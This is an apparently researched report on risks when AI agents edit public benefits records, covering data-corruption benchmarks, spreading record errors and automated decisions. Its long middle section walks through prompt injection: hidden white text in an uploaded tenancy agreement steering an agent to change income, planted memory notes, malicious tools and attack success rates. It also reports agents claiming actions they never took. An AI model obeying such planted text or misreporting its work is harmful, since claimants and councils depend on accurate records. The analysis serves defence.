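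An agent can also select many wrong people at once if it writes a database command whose conditions match more records than it intended. *MongoBench* (Chen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could identify which records a query would affect before running it. Searching with the query's own conditions gave a reliable list, but on 28 per cent of the items, one of the four models never ran conditions that passed a check against the intended query. A council would therefore do better to have ordinary software copy the conditions from the proposed update, run the search and count the results.

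Merged files are hard to detect because every entry is correct for one of the people whose files were combined. The twin sisters' merged file has a real address, employer and bank account, so checking any one field reveals no error.

Agents are especially likely to overwrite a newer value with an old one, because a model may spend minutes between reading a file and changing it. In an example from *CoAgent* (2026), one agent copies a setting from a live system while another agent is repairing it, so the copy preserves the fault. Databases have long guarded against stale writes by checking, at the moment of writing, whether the record has changed since the agent read it. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) points out that the open question for agents is which changes should block the write. If any change does, a corrected phone number stops an unrelated address update. A narrower check tests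 only whether the facts the update relies on still hold.

A check that runs when an agent writes also misses agents that only read. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) describes an agent that read the first version of a support ticket and handed the case on before another agent rewrote the ticket. The first agent had written nothing, so the system had nothing to check. In a benefits office, one agent could similarly pass last month's income figure to another that calculates the award.

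### What repeated editing does to a document

A case file can go through many edits over the years, and an error in one edit carries over into the next. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measures how this damage builds up. Its benchmark, DELEGATE-52, came out in April 2026 and covers 19 models and 52 fields of work, including accounting, genealogy and crystallography.

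The benchmark needs no separate answer key because every edit is reversible and a perfect model would return the original document. In one test, the model splits a non-profit's accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense. In a new session, it receives those files and merges them back into one ledger in date order. The researchers chained ten of these round trips, or 20 interactions, and compared the document with the original after each round trip. A model that changed nothing would also score perfectly, so they checked that the models were attempting the edits.

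For each field of work, the researchers wrote a program that breaks a document into its parts and compares them with the original. In a recipe, the ingredients and the steps each count for 40 per cent of the score and the tips for 20. Reordering the ingredient list doesn't lower the score, but changing 200 grams of butter to 800 lowers it a lot. A score of 75 per cent means that a quarter of the weighted content was lost or altered, which isn't the same as a quarter of the lines being wrong.

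After 20 interactions, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 80.9 per cent, Claude 4.6 Opus 73.1 and GPT 5.4 71.5, an average loss of about 25 per cent for the three best models. Across all 19 models, the average loss was about half. Results varied greatly by field. Most models handled Python code almost perfectly, but even the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 98 per cent in only 11 of the 52 fields. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest mostly altered it. Altered content is worse for a public register, because an office can find a missing entry by counting, but not a changed amount.

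A council might hope to predict this damage from a short trial. The three best models averaged 95.1 per cent after two interactions. If every round trip preserved the same share of what was left, ten of them would leave 0.951¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. The models did better than that:

| Interactions | Average score of the three best models | Prediction at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95.1% | 95.1% |
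| 6 | 87.9% | 86.0% |
| 10 | 81.8% | 77.8% |
| 14 | 77.7% | 70.3% |
| 20 | 75.2% | 60.5% |

The three models lost 4.9 points in the first round trip and only 0.6 in the last. One likely reason is that most document sets had fewer than ten different edits, so the later round trips repeated earlier ones. About 80 per cent of the total loss came from what Laban and colleagues call critical failures, which are drops of at least 10 points in one round trip. Claude 4.6 Opus had a critical failure in 13.7 per cent of runs during the first round trip. If every run had faced that risk in every round trip, about 77 per cent would have had at least one critical failure by the end, but only 49.7 per cent did. Some documents are apparently much easier for a model than others, and after a while most of the runs without a critical failure are those on easy documents.

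Simple compounding therefore overstates the average loss, but the average is a poor guide to the loss in any particular kind of file. A short trial can also lead to choosing the wrong model. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost level after two interactions, at 91.5 and 91.1 per cent, but finished at 48.3 and 64.1 per cent. The damage continued when the test was extended to 100 interactions, and GPT 5.4 fell below 60 per cent.

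All four OpenAI models did worse when the researchers gave them a basic harness, the software that lets a model call tools, so that they could read and write files and run code. Their scores fell by about 6 points on average after 20 interactions, and GPT 5.4's fell from 71.5 to 68.3 per cent. With tools, the models had to process two to five times as much text, and they often rewrote files by hand when they could have run code.

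These figures don't transfer directly to an agent that updates a benefits file one field at a time. DELEGATE-52 makes the model reproduce whole documents, so any line can change. An agent that calls an address tool sends only the new address, so the other fields stay the same. The results matter more for agents that rewrite case notes, combine files or convert old records to a new format. Microsoft's follow-up to the paper, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, describes the benchmark as a stress test and says the harness does not represent production systems, which can add verification steps. That is fair, but Microsoft sells such systems and gives no figures for how much verification helps. Models are also improving fast. GPT 4o, which is 16 months older than GPT 5.4, scored only 14.7 per cent, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all released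 newer models since the test.

### Tests that inspect the database afterwards

Several recent benchmarks resemble a benefits office more closely, because the agent changes separate records through tools and the researchers then inspect the result. *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) tested GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini 4 Argon, Grok 4.7 and Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 tasks at two simulated banks. Half the tasks began with a single instruction. In the other half, a simulated colleague supplied information, approved actions and sometimes changed the instructions. Each model tried each task eight times.

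The models fully completed between 34 and 55 per cent of their attempts. A full pass also required correct messages and proper approval, so a failed attempt did not always leave a wrong record. But many did, and some of the errors would be hard to spot:

- In a task about returned goods, the agents deducted processing fees from a customer's refund and then charged the same fees again. This happened in 27 of 32 attempts. In most of them, the customer ended up $344.20 short.
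- In a task to divide $40,000 among three partners, Gemini and Grok got the shares wrong in 15 of 16 attempts. One partner received $165 too much and the others too little, but the payments still added up to exactly $40,000.
- In a loan file, the agents replaced a review note and dropped its statement that the supporting documents were already attached. They did this in 31 of 32 attempts.

A bank that checked only totals would have accepted the division of the $40,000. The lost review note resembles the damage in DELEGATE-52, since the agent replaced a whole text instead of adding to it. If a benefits agent summarised a case and dropped the line "medical evidence received", the claimant might have to prove her disability again.

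Sol attempted each of the 25 single-instruction tasks eight times. It passed 55 per cent of all attempts, and it passed 8 of the tasks every time. If its chance of success had been 55 per cent on every task, it would have passed all eight attempts on fewer than 1 per cent of them. Its failures were therefore concentrated in particular tasks, which an office could find by repeated testing and keep for staff. This would not work with Gemini, which passed 38.5 per cent of attempts and passed no task all eight times. On 19 of the 25 tasks it sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed, so an office that tested each task once would often have drawn the wrong conclusion.

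Bank-World has its own weaknesses. AI models helped write the tasks, and Grok played the colleague. Sol graded the attempts, including its own, although a second AI judge agreed with it on about 98 per cent of full-task results. The tasks also don't show how often such cases would come up in a real bank.

An older banking test suggests that agents struggle both to find the right rules and to apply them. In *τ-Knowledge* (2026), an agent helps a simulated customer by searching a bank's documents for the relevant policy and then changing the bank's database. An attempt succeeds if the final database matches the correct one. *Learning on the Job* (2026) reports that leading models succeeded in about 25 per cent of single attempts, and only about 40 per cent when the researchers gave them the necessary documents. A benefits agent would face a similar task with its office's manuals.

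Health records have received more attention than benefits files. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 tasks based on real consultations between doctors, with an average of 27 tool calls each, and uses software to check which orders the agent actually created. GPT-5.5, the best of 12 models, completed 46.3 per cent of tasks in a single run and 28.0 per cent in all three runs. When GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 failed to carry out an action, they had usually described the correct order in their note but never entered it. The next doctor to read that note would reasonably assume that somebody had ordered the test.

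In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent acts the same way each time it is given identical inputs. They ran 50 health-record tasks five times each, using two small models that a hospital could run on its own computers. With Llama-3.1-8B at a fairly high randomness setting, the orders differed between runs in all 43 tasks where the model ordered anything. In 26 of these it placed an order in some runs and none in others, and in 28 it ordered something different, such as another dose or another laboratory test. Much of this variation did not show up in pass-or-fail scores, because in 22 of the 43 tasks the model failed every time but in different ways.

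With its randomness set close to zero, the same model never varied the clinical content of its orders, but it still sometimes sent them to different parts of the record system. These models are much weaker than the ones in Bank-World, and Bellibatlu and colleagues don't claim that their rates apply elsewhere. They also found that the benchmark they used, MedAgentBench, checks only the format of the agent's orders and then reports success without carrying them out. When the researchers sent orders to the real record software, it rejected some that the agent had treated as placed. An agent in a benefits office should therefore reread the file after each write, because a success message may mean only that the command was well formed.

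None of these benchmarks uses benefits files. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (2026) reviewed 1,304 papers on agent benchmarks and found none that met all its criteria for public-sector use. Relevance to public-sector work was among the biggest gaps. A council that wants an error rate for the formula for standing wrong records will have to measure it on its own cases.

### How one wrong entry reaches other offices

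Public bodies have long dealt with silent errors that spread through data sharing. The two best-documented cases, neither caused by an AI agent, are false death records in the United States and merged identities in Britain.

The US Social Security Administration (SSA), which pays pensions and disability benefits, records deaths in a central database and copies them to a list, the Death Master File. Other federal agencies and outside organisations use the list to prevent fraud. According to the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Beneficiaries Incorrectly Recorded as Deceased* (2026), SSA recorded 5.6 million deaths in 2025 and determined that 12,504 of those records, or 0.22 per cent, were wrong. Some errors occur when a technician processing a genuine report types the wrong Social Security number. Others occur when a relative, a bank or another agency reports a death by mistake. SSA cannot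 identify the main causes because its staff often don't record the cause of an error.

The rate for ordinary reports may be higher than 0.22 per cent, because 5.6 million is an unusually large total. InvestmentNews' *Social Security Administration sets record straight on dead people getting benefits* (2025) quotes the agency as saying it receives more than three million death reports a year, just over half that total. If most of the extra entries in 2025 were old deaths that SSA added late, the rate for new reports could be around 0.4 per cent. The inspector general also counted 24,219 benefit recipients who had at least one false death record between 2020 and 2024.

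A false death record can do more than stop a person's benefits. Employers, lenders, credit agencies and state governments also use the list, as PBS reported, and each may act on a false death without asking SSA. The Washington Times (2015) described the Senate testimony of a woman named Rivers, who had twice been put on the list by mistake. Employers and landlords turned her down, and for a time she lived in her car. A bank refused to open an account for her and would not say why for an hour, until the manager told her that her number had been deactivated "due to death". It took her four years to clear up enough of the damage to get a credit card. SSA now gives people in her position a letter to show to banks and other organisations, which suggests that it cannot correct every copy of the list itself.

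Britain's interior ministry, the Home Office, keeps immigrants' identities in a database called the Person Centric Data Platform. Caseworkers use a separate program, Atlas, which draws on this data. In some records, the database merged the details of two or more people into one identity. In April 2024, a minister told Parliament that the Home Office had found about 46,000 records with an identity problem and had resolved more than 13,000 of them (Church in Parliament, *Bishop of Southwark asks about errors in immigration data systems*, 2024). The minister said that Atlas was not at fault. This is probably true, but a caseworker who opened Atlas would still see the merged identity.

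*More than 76,000 migrants affected by Home Office database fiasco*, by Dyer, Taylor and Syal, used leaked documents to report a larger number. Biometric Update explains that such a total comes from a Home Office tool having flagged more than 38,000 errors, each affecting at least two people. The official figure counts records and the press figure counts people, so the two don't necessarily conflict. Another minister's answer, in Parallel Parliament's *Immigration* (2024), put the problem at about 0.02 per cent of customer records. In a database of around 230 million records, if both official figures are right, that still means tens of thousands of people.

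A merged identity may come to light only when someone has to rely on it. The Independent reports that border staff told one traveller the details of a Canadian's immigration history, although she tried to explain that the system had merged their identities. Britain has replaced most physical immigration documents with eVisas, which are online records of a person's status. Computer Weekly describes a man whose account kept showing incorrect passport information and an expired student visa instead of his new spouse visa. The data protection regulator found a breach of the law in his case. The Home Office has not published the total number of eVisa errors. *Open Letter for an inquiry into the ico over evisas* (2026), from the digital-rights organisation Open Rights Group, argues that the regulator has not done enough about these errors.

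Errors in Home Office data have also caused harm when other organisations acted on that data. In 2016, the chief inspector of borders and immigration found that such errors had led banks to refuse accounts to hundreds of people and the licensing agency to wrongly take away others' driving licences, according to The Register's *Blighty's Home Office database blunders will deprive hundreds of GB driving licences* (2016).

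An agent's mistakes would spread in the same way, because a data exchange copies an entry regardless of who or what wrote it. To match SSA's 2025 accuracy, an agent would have to get 99.78 per cent of death entries right. The agents in the benchmarks failed about half their tasks or more, but those tasks were much harder than entering a death, so the results don't show whether an agent could meet that standard.

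Data sharing can also defeat a check an agent might use to catch its own errors. Suppose the agent enters a wrong date of birth in the housing file, and an overnight exchange copies it to the tax office. If the agent later compares the two files, they will agree. A council should therefore count agreement between two records as evidence that they are correct only if it knows that the offices got their information separately.

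## How can a submitted document redirect an agent?

Someone who writes a document for an agent to read, such as a tenancy agreement, can deliberately cause a mistake by including text that the agent obeys as if the council had written it. This is called prompt injection, where an AI system follows text as an instruction when it was given that text only as material for its task. The attacker needs no password and can use the same upload form as everyone else.

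### Why public bodies are exposed

A company can often choose whose documents its agent reads, but a benefits office has to accept evidence from anyone who applies, and applicants have a stake in the result. The office also can't discard a document just because it looks odd, since it may be the only proof of someone's rent or disability. An applicant who is turned down can usually apply again.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes tests by Gray Swan, a security firm, on 85 recorded tasks of coding agents and personal assistants. Gray Swan planted attacks only where any malicious person could reasonably place text, with no limit on its length. An upload form for supporting evidence meets both conditions.

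The person who uploads a document may not be the attacker. Landlords write tenancy agreements and employers write pay slips, so a landlord could hide text in his standard agreement and his tenants could upload it in good faith. The Record describes a similar example from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), in which a job applicant hides text in a CV and the system meant to assess the CV follows that text instead.

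### Why a model confuses material with instructions

Databases once had a similar problem. In an SQL injection attack, someone types part of a database command into a web form field, such as the surname box, and badly written software runs it. Programmers largely solved this with parameterised queries, in which the software first fixes the command, leaving a gap for the surname, and then supplies the surname separately. Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection* explains that the database then cannot interpret the input as an instruction, whatever it contains.

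A language model receives the council's standing instructions, the claimant's form and the tenancy agreement as one sequence of text, and predicts what should come next. Developers can label the parts and train the model to give the council's instructions priority, but this only makes the model more likely to respect the labels. NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* describes such measures as an attempt to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that "inherently does not distinguish between the two". It suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". The term comes from "confused deputy", a program with high privileges that someone with low privileges induces to act for them.

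Separating evidence from instructions is even harder in benefits work, because legitimate letters are full of requests. "Please pay my rent directly to my landlord" is part of the evidence, and the agent is supposed to act on it. A model trained to ignore every instruction in a document couldn't process such requests. The agent has to determine which changes this sender may request through this kind of document, and it can't do that from the letter's wording alone.

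### One attachment and five trust boundaries

Suppose a claimant reports a move and uploads her tenancy agreement, and the council's agent has the task of updating her address. The agreement contains a passage in white type on a white background. The passage leads the agent to lower the income in her file as well, which raises her benefit. The attack crosses five trust boundaries:

1. **From the public to the council.** The upload form accepts the file. A virus scanner finds nothing wrong, because the file contains no harmful program.
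2. **From the file to the model.** Software extracts the text and places it next to the council's instructions. The extraction discards the colour of the type, so words that a clerk could not see look like all the others.
3. **From the model to its tools.** The model adds the income change to its plan and outputs a request for it. The request now comes from the council's own software, and the update tool has no information about which document prompted it.
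4. **From the tool to the record system.** The benefits system checks the agent's account, finds that it may edit the whole file, and stores the lower income.
5. **From the record system to other offices.** Payment software calculates a higher award, and a data exchange passes the false income on.

Of these boundaries, a language model changes the second and third. In conventional software, the text of an attachment would never become a command to the benefits system. The council's choices matter most at the fourth boundary, because an account that could edit only the address would have stopped this attack even after the model had followed the hidden text.

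A claimant who simply forges a tenancy agreement to inflate the rent can deceive an agent and a clerk alike. The council can defend itself by asking the landlord or comparing the figure with another source. Those checks may not expose an injection attack, because every statement in the visible agreement may be true. A clerk would either not see the hidden passage or find it very strange. An injected instruction can also change any field that the agent can edit, whereas a forged tenancy agreement can change only what such an agreement is evidence for, such as the rent or the address.

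Some documents fall in between, such as one with a false stamp reading "identity checked by the council", which might persuade a hurried clerk as well as an agent. The council can treat the stamp as a forgery, as long as its agent never accepts claims about the council's checks from outside documents.

### Memory, reference material and tools

An attack can also take effect some time after the document is submitted. Many agents keep notes from earlier contacts, and *From Thinker to Society*, a survey by Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), warns that material planted in those notes can lie dormant and get past defences that examine one interaction at a time. For example, a false note that a claimant proved her identity in person could have no effect for months, until she asks to change her bank account. The agent would then find the note in its own memory, which the council probably counts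 as a trusted source.

Embrace The Red's *Breaking Opus 4.7 with ChatGPT (Hacking Claude's Memory)* tried to plant false information in the memory of Claude Opus 4.7, a model from the American developer Anthropic. The model stored it in 5 of 10 tries, although in all ten it had either detected a possible injection or questioned whether it should store the information. Ten tries with one method give only a rough rate, but they show that a model can have doubts about information and still store it. The danger is greater when an agent shares memory between cases. For example, a planted note saying that one landlord's agreements need no checking would affect all his tenants.

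An attacker can also redirect an agent through the reference material it consults. OWASP warns of "knowledge poisoning" in systems that look up documents before they answer. Outsiders can't easily alter a benefits manual that staff write, but they have a better chance of influencing an agent that consults public web pages or learns from a library of past cases that includes applicants' letters.

Third-party tools can send instructions too. The Australian Signals Directorate guidance notes that a tool's reply can contain any text, and that agents are more likely to choose tools with persuasive descriptions. In one of its scenarios, an agent picks a malicious tool whose reply contains harmful instructions that then compromise a second agent. A council that rents an address look-up service could face the same problem if someone took over the supplier. But because the reply should contain only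 an address, ordinary software can reject anything longer, which it can't do with a four-page letter from a doctor.

### How often attacks succeed

Gray Swan ran a public competition in which 464 people tried to manipulate 13 leading models through outside content without the user noticing. They succeeded in 8,648 of 272,000 attempts, or about 3 per cent, according to *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026). Success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

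The success rate of a single attempt is a poor guide to how often a persistent attacker will succeed. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes another Gray Swan test of Opus 4.5, in which a single strong attack succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time. The figure rose to 33.6 per cent with ten attempts and 63 per cent with 100. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, those figures would have been 38 and 99 per cent. The real figures are lower, probably because some situations are much harder to attack than others and extra attempts there achieve little.

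The risk also depends on how an agent reaches its tools. According to VentureBeat, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment failed in all 200 attempts. When the model operated a graphical screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time. By the 200th attempt, the figure was 78.6 per cent without safeguards and 57.1 per cent with them. This is a problem for public bodies with old record systems that other software cannot connect to, because an agent may have to use the same screens as the staff.

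Newer models do better on some of these tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, reports five sets of results:

| Test of Fable 5.1 | Attempts per scenario | Did the attacker adapt? | Success without injection filters | Success with added safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library of 1,804 known attacks | 15 | No | 1.0% chance of at least one success | Not reported |
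| Web browsing | 10 | No; attacks developed against an older model | 2.64% of attempts, 10 of 110 scenarios | None |
| Operating a screen | 200 | Yes, to the test scenarios | 0.07% of attempts, 2 of 14 scenarios | 0.07% of attempts, 2 of 14 scenarios |
| Coding, earlier attacker | 200 | Yes, to the test scenarios | 9.26% of attempts, 31 of 40 scenarios | 2.05% of attempts, 18 of 40 scenarios |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 | Yes, to the test scenarios | 56.87% of attempts, 38 of 40 scenarios | 12.80% of attempts, 36 of 40 scenarios |

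The attackers in the last three rows are AI systems that Gray Swan trained on the same scenarios it later used for the test. Anthropic calls this a very permissive threat model, because real attackers usually don't know the details of their target and risk detection if they keep trying.

The high coding rates partly reflect which model answered. When a safety filter judges that a request concerns hacking, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers in place of Fable 5.1. In the test with the stronger attacker, this happened to about 64 per cent of requests, and every successful attack went through the older model. None succeeded among the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, but the filter had already removed the requests that looked most like hacking, so the remaining ones may have been easier to resist. A council should ask its supplier which models may read its documents, since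 the product named in the contract may use more than one.

Other developers' models did worse on the library of known attacks. Attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 9.2 per cent of the time against the best of them, Gemini 3.7 Flash, and between 24 and 53 per cent of the time against most of the others. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 had few failures when the attack came directly through the chat and more when it came through tools and outside content, which is how a claimant's attachment would arrive. NeuralTrust, a security company, says the strongest version of GPT-5.6 scored 1.000 for robustness on connectors but 0.910 on function calling, the mechanism by which a model requests an action from a tool. PromptArmor, another security company, reports in *FrontierBreach* that its attacks have worked on leading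 models from every provider, including Gemini 4 Carbon. Both companies gain customers when people worry about such attacks.

Cheaper models can be easier to redirect. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026), Claude Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's larger models against adaptive attackers, but in another test by Gray Swan it was easier to redirect than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5. Anthropic designed Haiku 5.5 for quick, repetitive work, and an office that processes thousands of letters a day would be tempted to use a model of this kind.

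These comparisons quickly go out of date. In July, prompt injection succeeded against Claude Opus 5 within 15 attempts 2.0 per cent of the time, according to Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). By September, Gray Swan had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the benchmark, and the figure for the same model was 4.8 per cent, probably because the benchmark had become harder rather than because the model had become weaker. *Beam Model Technical Report* also warns that comparisons between different developers' models may be unfair, because Gray Swan's automated attacker was trained against Claude models.

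### Why a low rate can still be too high

A benefits agency's risk depends on the combined attempts of all its applicants. Suppose it receives a million documents a year, and 100 people each send one containing an attack. If a single attempt against Fable 5.1 succeeds 0.1 per cent of the time, the agency has about a 10 per cent chance of at least one success in a year. If each person tries 15 times, each has a 1.0 per cent chance of succeeding. The agency should then expect one person to succeed each year, and the chance of at least one success is 63 per cent. With a model for which each person's chance within 15 attempts is 24 per cent, it should expect 24 people to succeed.

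This calculation assumes that attackers act independently. But anyone who finds an attack that works can post it online, and every later applicant can copy it. The agency might see no successful attacks for two years and then hundreds in a week. Its openness would also help attackers. Public bodies often have to disclose which supplier they use, and an attacker may be able to check an online account within minutes to see whether a change went through.

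Claimants generally have to give their names, so someone who hides instructions in a document to raise her own benefit leaves evidence in her file. An amateur's attack would also probably succeed less often than those in the benchmark, which Gray Swan selected because they worked on several models. The threat is greater from people who don't apply under their own names, such as a gang using stolen identities, and from a landlord who hides instructions in documents that his tenants upload.

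### What filters and training can do

A filter checks a document for injected instructions before the model acts on it. In the test with the stronger attacker, Anthropic's filter cut the share of attempts that succeeded from 56.87 to 12.80 per cent, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios. Filters make attacks take more time and resources, which helps most if the office notices repeated failures and investigates the sender.

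A filter's false alarms harm honest applicants. If a filter wrongly flagged 1 per cent of clean documents and each attacker tried once, the flagged documents at the agency above would include about 10,000 false alarms a year and at most 100 real attacks. Somebody would have to read them all, but discarding them would be worse. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes tests in which a filter called PromptGuard removed any document it flagged. Under one attack, the agent behind it completed only 16.19 per cent of the users' real tasks because it no longer had the data it needed. In a benefits office, the missing data would be a claimant's evidence.

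Developers also train models to resist attacks by collecting ones that work and retraining the model on them. However, a large collection can contain the same trick thousands of times. Researchers in Canada, China and Sweden compared two automated attack tools on a small model, Qwen3-4B. One produced 7,132 successful attacks and the other 4,282. New attacks succeeded on up to 19 of 40 difficult tasks against the model retrained on the larger collection, and on up to 11 against the model retrained on the smaller one. The test is small, but the same pattern appeared in three of the four comparisons. A supplier's statement that its agent was trained on thousands of attacks is therefore little evidence of resistance without a count of the different techniques.

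The same researchers built a training system, PIPETTE, that rewards the attack tool for finding new techniques and teaches the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. Ready-made attacks then succeeded less than 0.5 per cent of the time on average, and the retrained Qwen3-4B completed slightly more ordinary tasks than before. Attackers who rewrote their text over about 250 tries still succeeded on up to 10 per cent of the difficult tasks. The check also relies on a clear request from a trusted user. In the council's case, the claimant sends both the request to change an address and the attachment with the hidden passage, so the agent would need a narrow statement of the task from the council itself.

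### Separating the reader from the part that acts

Because some attacks will fool the model, other defences limit what happens next. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveys 21 systems that let users set an agent's permissions, and also describes the wider research on securing agents. One approach, used in a system called CaMeL, is to give different tasks to separate language models.

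For the council, one model could read the tenancy agreement without access to the file or any tools. It would fill in a short form with an address, a start date and a monthly rent, and ordinary software would reject anything that didn't fit. A second part, which never sees the agreement, would receive the completed form and update the address. The hidden passage about income could still mislead the first model, but the form would give that model nowhere to enter anything about income.

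The attacker could still make the first model enter a false rent or address. With separation, however, the injection works much like a forgery, because it can corrupt only the facts that the document is supposed to prove. This is a large improvement, because the council already knows how to check a rent with a landlord. A text box on the form would undo much of this improvement, because if the first model could use it to pass on a summary, an attacker could try to get an instruction into that summary.

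The drawback is that such systems are hard to keep flexible, as Michael and Roesner note. A handwritten note saying that the claimant's son is staying at the old flat has no box on the form either, so it has to go to an official, even though the council bought a language model partly to handle such notes.

Information flow control tracks where each value came from. Software attaches a label to every piece of data, carries the label along when the agent copies or combines data, and checks it before a tool runs. Many of these systems use labels to keep private data out of public tools, while still allowing public data into tools with access to private data. A record system also needs labels for trustworthiness. The council could specify that a rent figure may come from a tenancy agreement, but a bank account number only from a form the claimant completed after logging in. An account number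 from an attachment would then carry the wrong label, and the software would block the write even if the model had copied the number accurately.

A blanket ban on data from outsiders would stop nearly all benefits work, since most facts about a claim come from the claimant. The office would instead have to decide which sources to accept for each field, and update the list as forms and laws change. Michael and Roesner describe such policies as exacting to write. None of the 21 systems they examined fully achieved all three of their criteria: little work for the user, formally defined rules, and enforcement that behaves the same way every time. Some researchers reduce the work by having a language model write the rules or the code that enforces them, but that model may also be vulnerable to injection.

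A simpler design rule is never to give one agent untrusted input, sensitive data and the power to act at the same time. An agent that reads letters but cannot open files has nothing secret to reveal, and one that edits files but reads only checked forms is hard for an outsider to manipulate. Case handling normally combines all three, so following the rule means dividing the job between agents. The agent that reads a letter then cannot check the files to see which of two people called J. Smith sent it. The council would need conventional software to identify the sender, or an official when the match is unclear.

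### Is a complete fix possible?

The NCSC warns in a blog post that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated" in the way that SQL injection can be, as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*. The argument is that if instructions and material reach a language model in the same form, training can make the wrong response rarer, but nobody can prove that no text will produce it. OpenAI also conceded in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

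The same article gives the strongest evidence for optimism about models. In Anthropic's own software, attacks on browsing agents that used Opus 5 failed in all 129 test scenarios. But in September, Gray Swan's stronger attacker succeeded in 90.93 per cent of its attempts against Opus 5 on coding tasks, or 18.21 per cent with Anthropic's filter on. The two results are compatible, because coding is a different setting and this attacker had unusual advantages, but together they make it hard to treat a perfect score against a fixed set of attacks as proof of safety.

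Architectural defences are compatible with the NCSC's argument because they don't depend on the model always resisting instructions hidden in a document. They separate commands from data, as parameterised queries do for databases, so the command is fixed in advance and the document can only supply a value. For a change of address, this seems enough to contain the problem, if the council also checks the values as it would check for forgery.

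A council can't easily buy such a design yet. Michael and Roesner found that five commercial agents from OpenAI and Anthropic mostly relied on frequent requests for the user's approval or on an AI reviewer that users could do little to inspect or control. Several of the research systems had formally defined rules, but none came with a proof that the software enforced them correctly. A council would have to write the design into its contract and test it.

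Separation also works badly for tasks that depend on judgement. An agent assessing whether someone is too ill to work has to weigh everything in a doctor's letter, including remarks that don't fit any field on a form. The part of the agent that makes the assessment must then read the letter or a free-text summary of it, and either can contain the attacker's instructions.

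## What goes wrong when a machine issues the decision?

If an agent judges whether someone is too ill to work, and its answer grants or refuses her benefit, it has issued a formal decision. The decision can be right and still be defective, because the law also governs who may decide, what the office must tell her and how she can challenge the outcome. The best-documented failures come from rule-based software, which issued decisions and accusations years before any public body used language-model agents.

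### What a decision adds to a data change

Suppose a housing benefit claimant moves to a cheaper flat and the council's agent enters her new rent correctly. The agent then lowers her award to the right amount and sends her a notice. The record is now accurate, but the decision can still fail in several ways:

| What the law may require | How the decision can fail although the amount is right |
|---|---|
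| Legal power to decide | The law gives the decision to an officer, and no officer made it |
| Reasons | The letter contains a standard paragraph and never mentions the new rent |
| Notice | The letter goes to the old flat |
| A time limit for appeal | The letter leaves out the deadline or gives the wrong one |
| Findings that bind later officials | The council accepted that she lives alone but did not record it, so the next official reopens the question |

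The rules differ between countries and programmes, and not every legal system makes findings binding. The rules also have a practical purpose, because appeals are one of the main ways an office learns of its mistakes, and a claimant who gets no reasons, or gets them after the deadline, is unlikely to appeal. In the formula for standing wrong records, a defective notice lengthens T, the time until somebody corrects the error.

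### Correct payments and defective decisions

The most detailed evidence on machine-issued decisions comes from *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans' Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) by VA OIG, the inspector general's office at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). The review examined automated grants of a monthly benefit for families of veterans who died of an injury or illness connected with their service. The software extracts data from documents such as the death certificate and the application, then applies fixed rules. If a claim meets every rule, the software writes the decision, authorises the payment and sends the letter with no human involvement. It cannot refuse a claim, and any claim it cannot grant goes to staff.

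The reviewers estimated that the software made about 8,100 such grants between September 2023 and August 2024. They sampled 80 grants for deaths involving high blood pressure, where early tests had suggested more errors, and 80 for all other causes of death. Deaths involving high blood pressure made up only about an eighth of the grants, so the reviewers weighted the results to represent the whole.

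| Defect | Sampled decisions affected (of 160) | Best estimate for all grants |
|---|---|---|
| The decision did not list the evidence properly | 160 | 8,119 |
| The decision lacked the long explanation that VA's manual required | 159 | 8,107 |
| The letter left out findings in the claimant's favour | 145 | 7,166 |
| An internal summary sheet had its contents in the wrong order | 134 | 6,493 |
| The payment was wrong | 9 | 418 |

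For most of its headline figures, VA OIG used cautious lower limits instead of these estimates. It reported that at least 8,000 decisions or letters had a legal or procedural defect, and that at least 190 decisions had payment errors, totalling at least $2.7 million. The sample contained only nine payment errors, so the true number is very uncertain. The best estimate was 418 decisions (range 124 to 713) and $6.7 million. The payment errors included grants for deaths unrelated to military service and grants to people whose eligibility the software had not verified. They also included wrong start dates and missing caregiver allowances, so some families received too little.

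For most of the grants, the available evidence showed that the family was entitled to the benefit, but the letter VA sent them was defective. Federal law requires VA to summarise the evidence and identify any favourable findings, such as that the veteran's death was connected with his service or that the claimant was an eligible dependant. These findings bind later officials unless there is a clear and unmistakable error. In the automated letters, the findings section typically referred the family to a generic attachment about the legal criteria, so a widow who later asks for an earlier start date may have to prove again that she was married to the veteran. She will also find the start date hard to check, because the letter omits the dates on which VA received her documents.

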